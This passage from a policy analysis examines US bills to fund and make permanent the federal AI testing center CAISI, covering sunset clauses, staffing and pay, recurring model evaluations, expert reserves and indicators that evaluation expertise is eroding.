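The proposal that has gone furthest is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on June 18. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version prepared for the committee's vote, would require the Commerce Secretary to appoint a director within three months. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISI had no such right when the White House was deciding what to do about Fable 5.

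The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action as of mid-November. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A similar bill, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), passed committee in September 2024 with endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but went no further.

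The new bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. An authorization only permits spending, and appropriators decide each year how much to provide. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer reports instead that a House rule stopped the amendments because bills may not authorize more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, currently $20 million.

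The evidence on whether a statute protects expertise is mixed. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but left its statute in place. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept its legal powers in 2025 but lost about a third of its staff. The Administrative Conference, whose statute also survived, reopened after 14 years. Keeping a statute costs almost nothing and preserves an office's authority, which makes the office easier to restart, but it does little to retain staff.

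Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already drafted a larger House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorize $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI charge fees to large developers and their auditors. CAISI could spend the fees without waiting for Congress to appropriate them, which would protect staff and tools from a budget cut. But the office would then depend partly on money from the companies it examines.

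The draft would also require developers to report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, which would again give information from developers to people who can evaluate models. Transformer reported in July that the draft had stalled because most Democrats thought its preemption of state laws was too broad. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about dangerous AI, while Republicans told Cybersecurity Dive that regulation could undermine innovation.

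Its sponsors then tried to pass it in pieces. One is the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In late August a House member was still pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bills may fare better in the next Congress. A House caucus formed in November to promote such legislation has seven Republicans among its 26 founders (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

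| Proposal | Money for CAISI | What companies would have to provide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Nothing; testing stays voluntary | Approved by committee June 25, 2026; no later action listed by mid-November |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | Public safety reports, incident reports, audits | Discussion draft, stalled by July 2026 |
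| FRONTIER Act | – | Incident reports within 72 hours; confidential reports on risks from internal use | Introduced July 2026; supporters sought a September committee vote |
| Institute for Progress | At least $84 million a year | Public information on managing the risks of automated AI research | Think-tank proposal |
| OpenAI blueprint | "Sufficient funding" | Pre-release tests, incident reports, outside audits | Company proposal |

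### A testing duty that depends on staff

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, once the center had enough expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed the legal deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that this requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It would be weakest when the center was most overloaded. Suppose the deadline were 30 days and CAISI could complete two evaluations in that time, which was roughly its average pace up to May 2026. If three developers each submitted a model in the same month, one would go on sale untested. If CAISI then lost half its evaluators,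 two of the three would, even though Congress had not voted to weaken the requirement.

Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. An extension would also give developers a reason to want CAISI well staffed, because slow tests would delay their models. But an administration could then delay a company's model by withholding resources from the office that has to test it.

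A federal law meant to strengthen oversight could also cause a lapse if it preempts state laws before replacements are ready. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks, and Khan warns that preemption could take effect years before CAISI has the methods to replace them. California's quarterly reports would then stop with nothing to take their place.

### Sunset clauses that plan for the ending

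Both House texts also have sunset clauses that would create a future lapse. The committee's text would end CAISI's legal basis five years after enactment, and the Great American AI Act would end it after three. Sunsets make Congress reconsider whether an office is still useful, which is reasonable in a field that changes this fast. But an abrupt sunset can go badly, as it did for the chemical security program, whose inspectors had to stop handling reports at once.

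Neither text provides for the center's records, staff or testing agreements after the final day. The rule that keeps companies' information confidential would expire with the rest of its section. Other exemptions in freedom of information law would probably still cover trade secrets, but a cautious company might share less in the final year.

A better clause would have three parts:

- **Notice:** CAISI would report to Congress 18 months before the end date, and GAO would review what the country would lose.
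- **Stages:** Companies would stop sending routine reports first, while incident reports continued for another year and staff kept their posts.
- **Preservation:** The confidentiality rule and a duty to keep the records usable would continue after the rest of the law expired.

A funded wind-down would cost about a year of salaries, and only if Congress let the law end. The wind-down needs instructions as well as money. The Office of Technology Assessment had money for an orderly closure but still disposed of its library and dispersed its staff. A careful sunset clause cannot help when a president revokes an executive order, as happened in January 2025.

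### Regular tests and usable records

A small program of regular tests would protect people and routines most directly. Each quarter, the same team could test a current model and repeat a standard set of tests on an old open-weight model. Testing the current model would keep the team's elicitation skills fresh. A drop in the old model's score would indicate that the team had lost skill, since the model and the tests should be the same each time.

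The monthly rates of forgetting in manufacturing give a rough idea of how often to test. The table shows the share of a team's know-how left just before the next round of testing, assuming each round fully restores it.

| Interval between rounds | Left at 4% monthly loss | Left at 6% monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 88% | 83% |
| Six months | 78% | 69% |
| One year | 61% | 48% |

These figures are optimistic, because one round probably does not restore everything, but they suggest that an annual exercise is too rare. Computing for ten attempts with each of three models every quarter would cost about $10,000 a year, based on UK AISI's estimate of about $85 for a full-length attempt on a cyber range with an Anthropic Opus model. Salaries would cost far more, perhaps $1.8 million a year for six evaluators at $300,000 each, including overhead.

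The best evidence for putting a testing schedule into law comes from the Agriculture Department's move of its research service to Kansas City. The service cut its other work but kept publishing the forecasts that a statute required. A legal duty to test every quarter might protect CAISI's tests in the same way. It might also leave CAISI running old benchmarks and designing no new ones, so the law should require it to replace some tests each year. The America First Policy Institute proposes that CAISI report quarterly to national security leaders on AI competition, which would at least give it a regular deadline.

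Good records protect tools and routines when people leave. For each evaluation, an office should keep the code, the exact software versions, the full transcripts and notes on the prompts that failed. A new team can then repeat the test and find out why its results differ. This takes a few staff hours per test and someone to check each year that the old tests still run. The chemical program had nobody doing those checks, so its data became unusable for auditors within about three years. Even good records have limits, as the Fogbank case showed.

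Companies could keep some of the archive. Under the Great American AI Act, a developer that removed sensitive passages from a published report would have to keep them for at least five years. Officials who returned after a lapse could then ask for material they had missed.

### Paying, borrowing and recalling experts

Special pay authority helps an office keep the people it most needs. The committee's text would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside normal federal rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, which is under $300,000. This limit is about $100,000 above the ordinary federal maximum, so paying all 15 at the top rate would cost about $1.5 million more a year. But the America First Policy Institute reports that the median software engineer at AI companies earns more than $500,000, and that experts who join the government often have to sell most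 of their shares in technology companies.

The cap of 15 is tight for an office that needs specialists in cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and statistics. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that testers are hard to recruit, FedScoop reported. Extra pay also cannot keep people whose findings nobody uses, and that may be CAISI's bigger problem.

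Secondments bring in current knowledge without permanent hiring. Government can borrow staff from universities, and the committee's text would allow exchanges with similar institutes in other countries. The Institute for Progress also wants CAISI to place its own staff inside frontier companies, where they could learn about internal models that outside testers rarely see. This would protect access better than almost any other measure, but it requires the companies' consent, and they could easily recruit the visiting staff.

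The government could also keep former evaluators on call. Under existing rules, a special government employee can work up to 130 days a year while keeping a private job. The America First Policy Institute proposes using this status for a "Tech Force Reserve" and suggests $100 million for a Pentagon version. A reserve for CAISI could be much smaller. Twenty former evaluators working ten days a year at $1,500 a day would cost $300,000, plus the cost of maintaining their security clearances. They could join one of the quarterly tests each year to stay in practice.

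A reserve could save months in an emergency because its members, unlike new recruits, would already have security clearances. But people have to be willing to come back, and most former chemical inspectors reportedly were not. Many reservists would also work for AI companies, so CAISI would have to keep them away from tests of models made by their employers or their employers' rivals. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint proposes temporary tours in government without any such restriction.

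### Spreading expertise across agencies and allies

If several agencies can test models, closing one office does not end the government's expertise. Suppose each of four offices had a one-in-five chance of losing its experts over five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of losing the experts at all four would be about one in 600. But the risks are linked, as the workforce cuts of 2025 showed when they hit both CISA and the Agriculture Department and threatened NIST.

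Spreading people out also leaves each team short of specialists. Four teams of six cannot cover as many subjects in depth as one team of 24, and one resignation matters more in a small team. The Institute for Progress would therefore make CAISI the hub, with agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury applying its findings in their own fields. That seems a better use of scarce evaluators, as long as the other agencies have people who understand the results.

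An October Senate bill would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*), so the Defense Department may get its own source of information. With those reports, the department could still learn about the models it buys if CAISI's information stopped, but it would learn less about companies that do not sell to it.

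UK AISI is the strongest foreign backup. It could train American evaluators during a lapse and share results on models that CAISI had missed. But in September 2026, the White House was reported to have asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, which showed that a dispute might cut off UK AISI's access as well as CAISI's.

### Would a statute preserve a weak office?

The usual objection to a permanent office is that agencies can outlive their purpose. The history of the Office of Technology Assessment weakens this objection, because it closed even though it had a statute. A more serious worry is that Congress would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent without giving it the means to influence decisions.

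The committee's text would deny CAISI any regulatory or enforcement power. It would allow but not require the director to publish evaluations, so it would not by itself have prevented the 2026 halt in publishing results on American models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the bill's funding, CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". Passing a modest bill could also make a stronger one less urgent, much as recommendations to strengthen GAO made reviving OTA less urgent.

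Supporters reply that Congress can amend a statute, and that legal status would make CAISI harder to close and more attractive to recruits. These are good reasons to pass the bill, provided lawmakers do not treat the bill as a solution to the problem of influence. The committee's text invites, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether CAISI needs more authority or a different home.

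Secrecy rules present a similar trade-off. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the Great American AI Act's audits and data-sharing requirements. Both House texts would bar CAISI from publishing information a company supplied unless the company consented, and would bar any government from using that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Companies would have less to fear from sharing, but if a court applied the ban on regulatory use to test results, CAISI might find a dangerous flaw that no regulator could act on.

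Cost is a strong objection only to the largest proposals, such as the Institute for Progress's. The regular tests, special pay and small reserve described above would together cost less than $4 million a year, based on the rough figures given. They would preserve a core of expertise but would not be enough to test every new model in depth.

### Early signs of erosion

An office can lose expertise for a year or more before anyone outside notices, so Congress or GAO would need to track several signs together.

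Vacancies are the easiest sign of lost expertise to track, but they can appear late. CISA kept nearly all its chemical security posts filled for more than a year after the program lapsed, then lost most of the staff within the next year. A better early sign is the number of essential skills that only one employee has. CISA's ransomware warnings relied on one employee for at least one essential skill while the program still looked healthy. Both House texts would require an annual report to Congress on gaps in CAISI's staff, which could include this count.

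The time from a model's release to a finished evaluation shows whether the office can keep up. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, which gives a starting point for open-weight models. If the median for similar models rose to 40 days, the office would be falling behind. Managers can hide a slowdown by running fewer tests, so the office should also report how many tests each evaluation included.

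**The share of staff who have tested a current model** shows whether practice is spread across the team. An office could count the evaluators who had personally tested a model released in the previous six months. If that count fell from 15 of 20 one year to 8 of 20 the next, more of the office's skill would depend on fewer people, even if the total number of evaluations stayed the same.

The gap between the agency's results and the developer's comes closest to measuring the agency's skill. If a developer reports that its model solved 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the agency gets only 45 from the same model on the same tasks, the agency may have failed to draw out the model's full ability. Or the developer may have used better tools or allowed more attempts, so evaluators should compare settings first. Chance could also explain some of the gap. If the two scores are treated as independent samples,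 the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so a single 15-point gap is only moderately strong evidence. Similar gaps on three or four successive models would be much stronger evidence.

An agency can check whether its skills are slipping by comparing its own test results with the developer's. Companies publish some results at release, but a required report would cover more tests and describe how the company ran them. When required reporting lapses, the agency loses one of the best ways to check its skills.
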